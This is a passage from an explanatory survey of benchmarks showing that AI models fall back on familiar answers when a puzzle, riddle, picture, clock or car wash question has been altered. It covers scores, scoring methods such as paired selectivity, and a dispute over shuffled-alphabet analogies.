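GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored higher in the first card than they had originally in either language, so small differences between sources mean little. The two cards agree more closely, with scores differing by about one point for each of the two models that appear in both. GPT-5.2 scored 6.6 points below GPT-5, a gap that is less likely to be noise and suggests that newer models aren't always better at this test. In the same card, GPT-5.2 scored 100% on two rounds of a difficult mathematics contest.

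Neither card gives scores by type, so it's unclear whether newer models still pick a wrong option or refuse to make deliberate mistakes. Scores for the strongest models of December 2026 don't appear to have been published.

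## Well-known puzzles and pictures with one detail changed

Most Inverse IFEval questions include an explicit instruction to do something unusual, but in an altered puzzle, only the changed detail shows that the usual solution is wrong.

### Rabbits that cannot breed

Fibonacci's medieval rabbit puzzle starts with one newborn pair of rabbits. Each pair takes a month to mature and then produces another pair every month. The number of pairs in month n is the number alive the month before, plus one newborn pair for each pair alive two months before:

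F(n) = F(n − 1) + F(n − 2)

In Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle, the number of pairs goes 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, reaching 144 in the twelfth month. If the first pair is permanently infertile, there are no births, so the answer is one pair however long the puzzle runs.

A version of this puzzle appears in ReasoningTrap, a test set that Jang, Kim and colleagues introduced in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (May 2025). In their example, a reasoning model rejected the literal meaning of "permanently infertile" as trivial, treated the phrase as "temporarily infertile", and went back to the Fibonacci sequence. A model without long reasoning correctly answered that the population stays constant.

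The set contains 80 altered puzzles, based on ten classic ones, and 84 altered mathematics problems. The original mathematics problems come from AIME, a US school competition, and from the hardest level of the benchmark MATH500. GPT-4o-mini proposed five altered versions of each of 220 problems, o4-mini filtered them, and a person with mathematical expertise checked the versions that remained.

### Counting only the attempts that noticed the change

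A model may fail because it misread the condition, or because it read the condition correctly and then abandoned it. To separate these cases, Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge from the first 15 paragraphs of each attempt whether the model had noticed the condition. Their main score, p-pass@1, ignores the attempts that had not:

p-pass@1 = correct attempts that noticed the condition / all attempts that noticed the condition

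If a model detects the condition in 80 of 100 attempts and gets 40 of those right, it scores 50%, because the score excludes the other 20 attempts.

In each pair in the table, the model before the arrow lacks the training or settings for long reasoning that the model after it has. Jang and colleagues call the first model in each pair a base model, but all of these are instruction-tuned assistants. The prompt also asked every model to reason step by step, so the table compares short written reasoning with long written reasoning. OpenAI's models are not in the table because they don't form clear pairs.

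| Models | AIME, noticed attempts | Puzzles, noticed attempts | Puzzles, all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct → QwQ-32B | 59.1 → 49.2 | 40.9 → 39.1 | 30.2 → 38.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.1 → 33.3 | 74.3 → 38.3 | 67.7 → 37.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 46.2 → 24.1 | 74.2 → 38.5 | 64.5 → 38.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 54.7 → 49.1 | 66.2 → 51.7 | 54.0 → 50.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.6 → 50.5 | 70.1 → 69.4 | 65.9 → 65.6 |
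| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 57.8 → 57.0 | 80.0 → 65.9 | 73.3 → 52.8 |

On the AIME problems, the error ranges for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (59.1 ± 7.8) and QwQ-32B (49.2 ± 6.8) overlap, so chance could explain the difference. The drops for the two Qwen3 models on puzzles are far too large for chance to explain.

The score also favours short answers. Fifteen paragraphs may cover all of a short answer, including its result, but only the start of a long one. The judge was told to check whether the text resembled the correct solution, so a short answer that passed was already likely to be right. Counting all attempts avoids this problem. On that measure, QwQ-32B did better on the puzzles than its partner, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did about equally well in both modes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and both Qwen3 models still did much worse with long reasoning.

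Jang and colleagues also measured how far the usual solution had crept into a model's reasoning. They converted each paragraph into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared it with the solutions to the original and altered problems:

contamination ratio = paragraphs closer to the original solution / all paragraphs

The ratio is the share of paragraphs in the reasoning that are closer to the original solution. It made little difference to the score up to about 40%, but above that the score fell sharply. In attempts that ended in a wrong answer, the ratio tended to rise as the reasoning went on.

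The ratio describes these failures better than it explains them, because a model that solves the original problem will almost always write text that resembles the original solution. The ratio also counts paragraphs in which a model considers the usual solution and rejects it.

### Discarding a condition as a typo

Jang and colleagues found three ways in which models discard a condition:

- *Interpretation overload:* the model considers many readings of the question and drops the plain one, as with the rabbits.
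- *Input distrust:* the model decides that the question contains a typo or a translation error. One puzzle says that it is not a Tower of Hanoi problem (a classic about moving discs between pegs), and a model took that statement for a mistake.
- *Partial instruction attention:* the model uses only some of the instructions, usually the last or most prominent.

A model may fail an altered problem because it takes the change for a typo, which is often a sensible assumption. People misquote puzzles, and hardly anyone who asks how a rabbit population grows has an infertile pair in mind. To test this explanation, Jang and colleagues told Qwen3-32B that the problem contained no typos and that it must follow the instructions as written. Its p-pass@1 on the altered AIME problems rose from 33.3% to between 38.2% and 45.3%, depending on the wording, compared with 75.4% on the unaltered problems. Suspicion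 of typos may therefore explain some of the failures, but a large gap remained.

The objection doesn't apply to some of the puzzles, because the literal question makes sense and has an easy answer. One asks how to measure 3 gallons with jugs that hold 2, 3, 4 and 5 gallons. Even someone who had meant to set a harder puzzle would have to accept filling the 3-gallon jug. Another asks for the fewest inspections needed to find a scroll whose position is already known. A third asks how to fit a car into an infinite garage that is only partly full, where the attendant can use an empty space. This is a less fair test, since moving every car along by one, the usual solution for a full garage, would also work. The published averages combine such items with ones like the rabbit puzzle, so they don't measure how often models fail when a typo is implausible.

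The mathematics problems have a different weakness. Of the six sample problems in the paper, three have faulty answers. One is to solve (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2. The key gives 3 and −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero. Another is to find the smallest positive value of (abc − def)/(ghi), where the letters stand for the numbers 1 to 9 and a to f are six consecutive numbers in any order. The key gives 1/36, but (1·5·6 − 2·3·4)/(7·8·9) is only 1/84. The third is to find the smallest value of a sum in which one number must be greater than 1, but no smallest value exists because that number can always be closer to 1. A model that checked its work would reject −1 and lose the point, so errors like this could count against reasoning models in particular.

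### When longer reasoning helps

Qwen3-235B did worse on these puzzles with long reasoning, but its reasoning version did better on Inverse IFEval. The most likely explanation is that the two tests require different work. Writing a sentence with exactly three typos, as in Inverse IFEval, takes planning, counting and checking, which a model can do in its reasoning. An altered puzzle is usually easier than the original, and reading it literally gives the answer in a step or two. Further reasoning mainly gives the model more chances to doubt the literal reading. Training could strengthen this doubt, because reasoning models practise on hard problems, where a trivial answer often means that the solver has misread the question.

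An experiment with shorter reasoning supports this account. When Jang and colleagues cut off Qwen3-32B's reasoning on AIME problems after 2,000 tokens, its p-pass@1 rose from 33.3% to 53.7% on the altered problems but fell from 75.4% to 31.1% on the originals. Results on Inverse IFEval's question correction items also fit. Those items likewise require the model to detect a fault unprompted, and Qwen3-235B did much worse on them with reasoning than without.

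But longer reasoning doesn't always hurt on altered problems. On the MATH500 items, o4-mini's p-pass@1 rose from 39.1% at low effort to 53.5% at high effort. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles. The strongest models were nearly perfect on the originals and much worse on the altered versions. Prompts that gave their reasoning more structure helped but didn't close the gap. Reasoning seems to help when a model uses it to check the problem's conditions, and to hurt when the model uses it to reconstruct the familiar problem. Testing this properly would require giving the same models both kinds of task, with reasoning switched on and off.

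### Riddles with the trick removed

Newer models make similar mistakes even without long reasoning. For *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) removed the trick from 30 popular riddles. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is named Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which needs no special explanation. Nine models answered each riddle ten times with reasoning mode off, giving one answer and a one-sentence explanation each time. One hundred people also answered six riddles each.

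| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 30.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.1% | 43.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 61.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 91.1% |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

In 90.8% of their errors on the altered riddles, the models looked for a trick that wasn't there. To test whether memorisation was the cause, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The more accurately a model could recite a riddle, the better it tended to do on the original and the worse on the altered version. But memorising a riddle doesn't always lead to the error. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each recited 43% of the riddles almost perfectly, yet Gemini solved most of the altered ones.

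A form of the typo objection applies here too, because a question that ends with "How is this possible?" usually has a trick. Fascendini and colleagues reply that even if it is reasonable to look for a trick, the models still failed to check whether the question needed one. The human scores suggest that most people find the literal answer natural, but they are weak evidence that people resist familiar answers better than models do. People failed to solve half of the original riddles, and the researchers excluded the few trials in which someone already knew the riddle, so people in the remaining trials had no memorised answer to resist.

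### Animals with an extra leg

With pictures, the correct answer is visible, so a model has less reason to guess what the user meant. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested five vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input. They altered pictures of familiar things, for example by giving a bird a third leg or an Adidas shoe a fourth stripe, and asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" As a control, they showed the models 66 unaltered pictures, and all five answered every question correctly.

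| Pictures | Change | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.1% |
| Game boards | One row or column more or fewer | 2.3% |
| Car and shoe logos | A different number of elements | 6.1% |
| Flags | One star or stripe more or fewer | 9.3% |
| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22.4% |
| Chessboards | One piece missing or replaced | 26.3% |

The average over these six subjects is 11.4%. The paper's own figure of 17.05% includes a seventh subject, optical illusions, whose score combines altered and unaltered pictures. Across the whole test, the models gave the usual answer 75.7% of the time.

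A simple classifier could identify the number of legs from the output of the models' vision components with 95.3% accuracy, so a failure in those components doesn't explain the result for legs. Removing the background, which makes a familiar subject harder to recognise, raised average accuracy from 17.1% to 38.1%.

Reasoning helped with the chess pieces, where the three reasoning models scored 27% to 44% and the other two about 9%. On a subset of the questions, accuracy rose to about 40% as the reasoning grew longer, then declined. Length may not have caused the decline, because models may reason longest about the pictures they find hardest. The usual answer kept becoming less common as reasoning grew longer, so models that reasoned longest often gave a different wrong count instead. When o4-mini could crop and enlarge the pictures, its accuracy rose steadily with the time it spent, but it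 used these tools on only 29.7% of the questions.

"How many legs does this animal have?" could also be read as a question about the species, but changing the wording seems to make little difference. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used 197 pairs of normal and altered pictures from the same test. With the original wording, a small Qwen model answered correctly for 138 of the normal pictures and gave the same answer for the altered version of 131 of them. When the question was "Count the legs of this animal", it repeated its answer in 120 of 132 cases.

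Vo and colleagues report similar failures in GPT-5 and Grok-4, and more recent models still have the problem. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 554 pairs of normal and altered pictures, using questions with four answer options. With reasoning off, average accuracy was 91.6% on normal pictures and 49.5% on altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on normal pictures, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on altered ones. In 77% of errors on altered pictures, the model gave the usual count, and models were much more likely to do this when a part was missing than when there was an extra one.

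Warning models that some pictures were altered, and telling them to count only what they saw, raised average accuracy by 4.3 percentage points. Switching on reasoning in four open models raised their average accuracy by 3.8 points. Reasoning in words may help so little because it doesn't make the model look at the picture again. That would fit o4-mini's steadier gains with cropping tools.

People scored 98.9% on the normal pictures and 97.5% on the altered ones. These scores use the majority vote of 25 people per picture, so a typical individual would probably score lower. In the test by Vo and colleagues, people under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%.

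### "Not" in questions about pictures

Models have trouble with negated questions about pictures, as they do with text. When Yoon and colleagues added a negation to questions about pictures, GPT-5.6 Luna changed a correct original answer in 61.4% of cases on one benchmark and 57.1% on another, somewhat above its overall average.

*Skeleton-and-Strategy Prompting* (Cai, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) tested five open models on NegVQA, a benchmark of negated picture questions, each with two answer options. The models scored between 51.0% and 73.2%, where guessing gives 50%. The researchers then added a rule to the prompt telling the models to remove the negation, answer the positive question, and choose the other option. Following this rule gives the right answer whenever the model can answer the positive question. The rule helped two models but hurt two others, including Qwen3-VL-2B, which fell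 from 51.0% to 29.8%. At that score, the model was mostly choosing the answer to the positive question, perhaps because it carried out the first two steps and skipped the third.

Models did better when the prompt included the pattern of the question, such as "Which X is not Y?", and a one-sentence strategy that the model had written for such questions. These prompts raised InternVL3-8B's score from 65.1% to 79.1% and improved the score of every other model tested.

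### Clocks that show 10:10

Programs that generate pictures also tend to produce the usual version of a thing when researchers ask for an altered one. Vo and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings in its logo and often got the usual four. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), only 36.4% of the generated pictures with an altered count were usable, compared with about 90% of those with an altered colour or shape, although some of the rejected pictures were rejected only because they were unclear.

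Clocks make this kind of default easy to measure. Advertisements nearly always show watches at 10:10, and image generators have probably learned this default from them. Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, asked 52 generators for pictures of three clocks in a row. When the prompt gave no time, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of the pictures. Cazzaniga then asked 20 current models for clocks showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. All three were right in 34% of the pictures when the prompt gave the times in digits, and in 30% when it described the position of each hand in words. When the prompt included a drawing of the three dials, the 18 models that accept one got all three right in 75% of the pictures. To score the pictures, AI models read the clocks without being told the requested times.

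The table gives results for five of the models. The second column counts single dials, and the last two count pictures with all three clocks right.

| Model | At 10:10 with no time given | Right with digits | Right with a drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 2.5 Sunburst | 4 of 27 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Seedream 5 Pro | 24 of 27 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| MAI Image 2.5 | 27 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Flux.2 Max | 27 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
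| Ideogram 4.5 | 6 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 7 of 9 |

GPT 2.5 Sunburst drew every requested time, but its default was weak. Seedream 5 Pro is better evidence that a generator can depart from a strong default, because it nearly always drew 10:10 when the prompt gave no time, yet drew the correct time whenever the prompt gave one. MAI Image 2.5 and Flux.2 Max drew 10:10 on every dial until they were given a drawing. Ideogram 4.5 rarely drew 10:10 by default and still got no picture entirely right when the prompt gave the times in digits, so its failures must have another cause. Across the 20 models, 44% of the wrong dials showed 10:10 when the prompt gave the times in digits.

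The drawing makes the request clearer, but it also makes the task easier, because the model can copy the angles of the hands instead of working them out. For some models, working out the angles may be the harder part. In a few pictures from an earlier trial, the requested time appeared as text on the dial while the hands stayed at 10:10.

Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, skipped that step by supplying the angles of the clock hands as numbers. Four older generators placed both hands within 6 degrees of the requested time in fewer than 1% of pictures. After the researchers trained one of them, Stable Diffusion 2.1, to use the numbers, it was that accurate in 63% to 78% of pictures, depending on who or what read the clocks.

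## The car wash question and how to score such tests

A model that misses the change in a riddle or a picture may be recalling the original. Some default answers come instead from a rule of thumb, such as walking to nearby places. In February 2026, a question for which this rule fails spread on social media. A user wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all four chatbots in the original post recommended walking.

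### 53 models and 10,000 people

The best-known figures come from Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, a post for Opper, which gives customers access to many models through one service. The models had to choose between "walk" and "drive" and give their reasoning. In a single run, 42 said "walk" and 11 said "drive". Wunderlich then asked each model ten more times. Five said "drive" every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and the older Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Another 15 said it at least once, and 33 never did.

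The overall rate barely changed between the first run and the repeats, from 21% correct to 20%, though Wunderlich describes the repeats as worse. The repeats mainly showed that a single answer doesn't reliably indicate how a particular model usually answers. For example, Perplexity's Sonar first answered "drive" because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. In the repeats it made the same argument but answered "walk" all ten times.

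Another company, Rapidata, gave 10,000 people the same choice, and 71.5% said "drive". Seven models beat that rate in the repeats, and GPT-5 roughly matched it by saying "drive" in seven of ten runs. The post doesn't explain why the other 28.5% of people said "walk", but they may have answered carelessly or pictured a different situation. Opper has a commercial interest in the subject, since the post advertises its product for adding context to prompts, but it published the data from every run.

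IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* reports that some defenders of the models blamed the question. It doesn't specify where the car is, and walking would be right if the car were already at the car wash. Claude Opus 4.5's answer, which was to walk there and then drive the car through the wash, may reflect this reading. But a user whose only car was at the car wash could not drive there, so the choice between walking and driving makes more sense if the car is at home. The usual wrong answer also gave reasons that don't depend on where the car is, namely that the distance is short and walking saves fuel.

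### Moving the car wash

To measure how distance competes with the need for the car, Li and colleagues varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They tested seven open models, making each one answer immediately, and compared the probabilities of the two answers:

s(d) = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

A score of zero means the model favours neither option. A positive score means it favours walking, and each additional point multiplies the odds of walking by about 2.7. The control question is about a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is near.

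If the need for the car settled the question, the car wash score would stay below zero at every distance, and Li and colleagues expected it to be flat. If that need were only one consideration among others, the car wash curve would have the same shape as the coffee curve but lie lower by some amount δ:

s_car wash(d) ≈ s_coffee(d) − δ

All seven models' results were closer to the second pattern. The last two columns give the shortest tested distance at which each model favoured driving.

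| Model | Coffee, score at 10 m | Car wash, score at 10 m | Drives for coffee from | Drives to car wash from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | 3 km | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

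The purpose of the trip affects the model's decision but doesn't determine it alone. At 10 metres, it lowers Qwen3-8B's score from 13.8 to 5.0, but the model still strongly favours walking. At 200 metres, the preference for walking is weak enough that the purpose changes the answer.

A correct answer can be misleading, as it is with the two GPT-OSS models. Needing the car lowers the smaller model's score for walking by an average of 2.0 points and the larger model's by 2.5. Despite these similar shifts, the larger model answers "drive" and the smaller one "walk", mostly because the larger one barely favours walking even when the trip is for coffee. The strength of the default affects the answer here, as it did with the ban on "Paris".

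The curves are less parallel than this summary suggests. The correlation between them is at least 0.80 for every model, but any two scores that fall with distance will be correlated. The gap also varies, and for Qwen3-8B it is 8.8 points at 10 metres but 4.9 on average. A falling curve is also not a mistake in itself, because a long distance is one more reason to drive. The clearest evidence is that six models switch from walking to driving as the distance grows, although the user needs the car at every distance.

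GPT-OSS-120B never switches, so its curve alone can't show that it ignores the condition. But its success did not carry over to Wunderlich's test, which used slightly different wording and asked for reasoning. There it answered "drive" in only one of ten tries.

### A benchmark of 500 prompts

Li and colleagues then built the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB) to measure how common such failures are. Its 500 prompts combine a tempting cue, such as a short distance or a low price, with an unstated condition. For instance, the user may need to bring something, or the shop may not offer the service. When the condition applied, 14 models chose correctly 84.2% of the time on average. They scored only 61.5% when something had to be at the destination, as in the car wash question, and between 82% and 93% on the four other types of condition. Accuracy rose from 70.0% to 84.3% as the cue became weaker.

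HOB includes rewritten prompts in which the condition no longer applies. In one, the user goes to the car wash to pick up a gift card, so walking is fine. Average accuracy on these prompts was 73.9%, which suggests that some models default to the cautious answer. However, the rewrites changed more than the condition, and the original and rewritten prompts differed in length by ten words on average.

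*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) found a similar weakness with 100 brainteasers. In one, the user must take a boat to a repair dock 100 metres along the shore and asks whether to walk or sail. Eight Claude and GPT models averaged 40% on questions of this type. But the benchmark has no matching questions in which walking would be right, so a model could do well on these by always recommending the vehicle.

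### Scoring answers in pairs

A model that answers "drive" may have inferred that the car must be at the car wash, or it may answer "drive" to every question of this kind. Paired scoring distinguishes these cases with a second question that is almost the same but removes that condition, which changes the correct answer.

Call driving the cautious action, because it works whether or not the car is needed. Let p_A be the rate at which a model chooses the cautious action when the condition applies, and p_R the rate when the condition has been removed. Selectivity is the difference between them:

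S = p_A − p_R

Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on the two versions:

balanced accuracy = ½ · (p_A + (1 − p_R)) = (1 + S) / 2

A model that always answers "drive" has p_A = 1 and p_R = 1. Its selectivity is 0 and its balanced accuracy is 0.5, no better than guessing, but it would score 100% on a test that only had questions about washing the car. A model that always answers "walk" also has a selectivity of 0. Claude Opus 4.6 had a p_A of 1.00 and a p_R of 0.18 on the pairs described below, so its selectivity is 0.82 and its balanced accuracy is 0.91.

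The formulas also show when one-sided scoring flatters a model:

p_A − balanced accuracy = ½ · (p_R − (1 − p_A))

Here p_R is how often the model applies a condition that isn't there, and 1 − p_A is how often it misses one that is. One-sided scoring therefore overstates balanced accuracy whenever the model applies absent conditions more often than it misses real ones. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a condition, so one-sided scoring overstates its balanced accuracy by half its p_R of 0.18, or 0.09.

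If a model always gives the same answer to a given question, selectivity is the share of pairs with both answers right minus the share with both answers wrong. The second share was almost zero in practice, so a selectivity of 0.82 means the model answered both questions correctly in about 82% of pairs.

### One hundred matched pairs

Li and colleagues used this scoring on CORE-100, a set of 100 scenarios, each with two nearly identical versions. In one scenario, the only change is that a couch becomes a lamp, which a person can carry. The two versions never differ in length by more than two words. Five trained raters judged each version, and a scenario qualified only if at least four chose the same action. Two other people checked that only the intended fact had changed. The researchers finalized the scenarios before testing any model on them.

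The original car wash question apparently didn't qualify. Its HOB label appears in a list of 15 scenarios that failed validation even after a rewrite, though the list doesn't give the reason for each.

The researchers tested ten models in July 2026, giving each version seven times as a choice between two options.

| Model | Condition applies (p_A) | Condition removed (p_R) | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy |
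|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
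| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

One-sided scoring overstated the performance of all ten models by 4 to 11 percentage points and changed their ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first on p_A alone but fourth on balanced accuracy, while DeepSeek R1 rises from fifth to second. One-sided scoring also overstated the human raters' performance by about three points, because they too over-applied conditions more often than they missed them.

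Nine of the ten models were less selective than the raters. The difference is within the margin of error for DeepSeek R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison is slightly unfair to the models, because the researchers kept only the scenarios on which the same raters agreed.

The models still did worst when something had to be at the destination. They chose the cautious action in 73% of those cases, compared with at least 92% for every other type of condition. GPT-5.4 chose it in only 47%, although it made no mistakes on the other types when the condition applied. When a user wanted new tyres for a car and the shop was across the street, the models answered "drive" 46% of the time on average.

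The questions are difficult partly because the condition is unstated, as defenders of the models argued about the car wash. Adding a clause saying, for example, that the couch is too heavy to carry raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy from 80% to 97% and GPT-OSS-120B's from 87% to 98%. An irrelevant clause about the colour of the couch's cover did not help. But the raters inferred the condition without the extra clause in 96% of cases, so the ordinary wording was clear enough for people.

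### Contradicting the default as a new default

If a test contains only questions whose obvious answer is wrong, a model can do well by learning to reject obvious answers by default, and it will then fail when the obvious answer is right. Across 19 scenarios, each with two versions, Claude Opus 4.6 usually chose the cautious action in both versions and never chose the tempting one in both. Similarly, models kept looking for a trick in riddles whose trick had been removed.

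CORE-100 doesn't show how the models acquired this habit of over-applying conditions. If they had memorised the viral car wash answer, we would expect them to do this mostly in similar scenarios. They did it in 19% of similar scenarios and in 21% to 28% of the others, so a more general preference for caution seems more likely.

That preference may be reasonable in an adviser. Someone who drives 50 metres to buy a gift card still gets the gift card, but someone who walks to the car wash can't wash the car. Selectivity counts the two mistakes equally. This makes sense for measuring whether a model takes the condition into account, but not necessarily for measuring how useful its advice is.

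### Prompts that seem to fix the problem

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car wash question 20 times under each of several prompts. With no added instructions, the model never answered "drive". When the prompt told it to set out the situation, task, action and result, it answered "drive" 85% of the time. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) found that the same method worked in all 100 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but in only 0% and 30% of trials when it was placed inside two longer prompts of the kind companies use in products. Since "drive" was always the right answer in these tests, the results don't show whether a prompt helped the model notice the condition or simply made it favour driving.

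Li and colleagues tested prompts on both of their benchmarks, including one that told models to list the conditions that must be true for the user to reach their goal. On HOB, this prompt raised the share of questions that GPT-5.4 answered correctly in all ten samples from 65.8% to 74.8%. On CORE-100, it left GPT-5.4's p_A almost unchanged and raised p_R by about 0.05, so selectivity fell by 0.04.

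Two other prompts asked models to reason step by step and to break the goal into steps. Of the 12 combinations of three prompts and four models, only one produced an improvement that survived correction for multiple tests, a 0.04 rise in DeepSeek R1's selectivity when it was asked to break the goal into steps. A fourth prompt told models to imagine that the most prominent resource or place was unavailable. DeepSeek R1 then much more often applied conditions that weren't there, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to 0.53. Its p_A hardly changed, so one-sided scoring would not have detected the drop.

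The answer format may have prevented some of these prompts from working. CORE-100 requires the choice on the first line of the reply, so a model that doesn't reason before replying must choose before it writes the list. DeepSeek R1, which does reason before replying, had both the largest gain and the largest loss.

Over-application doesn't explain GPT-5.4's nine-point gain on HOB either, because its score rose both when the condition applied and when it didn't. HOB uses free-form answers and a language model as judge, and either could account for the different result.

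The information given to the judge can distort the scores. When Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade a sample of CORE-100 answers using only the question and the correct answer, it made no mistakes in 480 cases. When they also gave it the original condition, such as the need for a vehicle, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the altered versions as wrong. Such errors can make a model that applies conditions only when they are relevant look as if it over-applies them.

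### Knowing a condition without using it

A model may answer "walk" even if it has learned that a car wash needs a car. In its reply to Wunderlich, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through the wash, but its final answer was to walk.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, looked for this knowledge inside two open models. A probe of the models' internal states detected whether the condition applied with 94.5% accuracy for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers then used activation patching to copy the internal state from a prompt that stated the condition into a run where the condition was only implied. This multiplied the odds of the right answer by about 600 in Qwen3-14B but had almost no effect in GPT-OSS-20B, although the probe had found the information there as well.

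They conclude that models represent the condition but fail to use it. The patching result for Qwen3-14B supports this, but the probe is weaker evidence. The researchers tested the probe on scenarios that weren't used to train it, so it can't have relied on particular words such as "gift card". It may still have detected some general difference between the two versions, such as how natural they sound.

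The same study found much more harm from prompting than CORE-100 did. Its prompts raised accuracy by only 1 to 4 points on average when the condition applied, and lowered accuracy by about 40 points or more when it didn't. On CORE-100, 14 of the 16 combinations of model and prompt changed p_R by less than five points. It is unclear why the results differ, but the scenarios or the grading could be responsible.

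### Results for later models

The car wash question has become less useful as a test because it is well known. Marina Danilevsky, a researcher at IBM, said models had already learned the example from the internet. Her colleague Chris Hay said the models that failed were typically small or had reasoning switched off.

Reasoning did matter in an informal test that Horrocks (2026) describes in *The Carwash Test, Part II*. In May 2026, Horrocks asked a version of the question once in each of many chatbot settings, and 21 of the 51 answers were wrong. With reasoning off, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 all answered "walk" in the same words, so these four failures were probably not independent. With reasoning on, only one of the four, GPT-5.4, failed. But Qwen3.6-Plus failed with and without reasoning, and Grok 4.3 failed when it set its own reasoning time.

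Other results also vary from run to run. In Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, a later poll of 35 models, 22 answered "walk" and 12 answered "drive". In one smaller Opper poll, GPT-5.5 answered "walk" and Claude Opus 4.8 answered "drive". In another, GPT-5.5 answered "drive" and Claude Opus 4.7 initially answered "walk".

A larger test suggests that newer models still overlook conditions when the question is unfamiliar. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests that can't work as described, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and added numbers that could prompt a calculation (*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*). Claude Opus 4.7 identified the problem and declined to go along with it in 54.8% of cases, GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5%, and the ten other models scored lower. GLM-5.1 noticed the problem but went ahead anyway in 44.0% of cases, which again suggests that models can know about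 a condition without acting on it.

These rates don't measure how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers selected requests that a strong model had got wrong. Every request also contains a trap, so the score doesn't measure whether a model would find fault with sensible requests too. No one appears to have published paired results for the strongest models of December 2026.

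## What failures show about general intelligence: the dispute over shuffled alphabets

A model that tells someone to walk to a car wash is wrong about one errand, but some researchers conclude from mistakes on anti-default tasks that language models lack the general reasoning ability that people have. One long exchange about whether this conclusion follows concerns a puzzle called a letter-string analogy.

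### One analogy in two alphabets

In a letter-string analogy, one string of letters changes into another, and the solver must change a third string in the same way:

a b c d → a b c e; i j k l → ?

Most people answer i j k m, because the last letter moved one place along the alphabet. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, did better than the average of 57 students on most types of these problems. They concluded that it had acquired an ability to reason by analogy.

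Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, challenged this conclusion with a shuffled alphabet:

xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse

Here is the same kind of problem in that alphabet:

b f z t → b f z n; p d i c → ?

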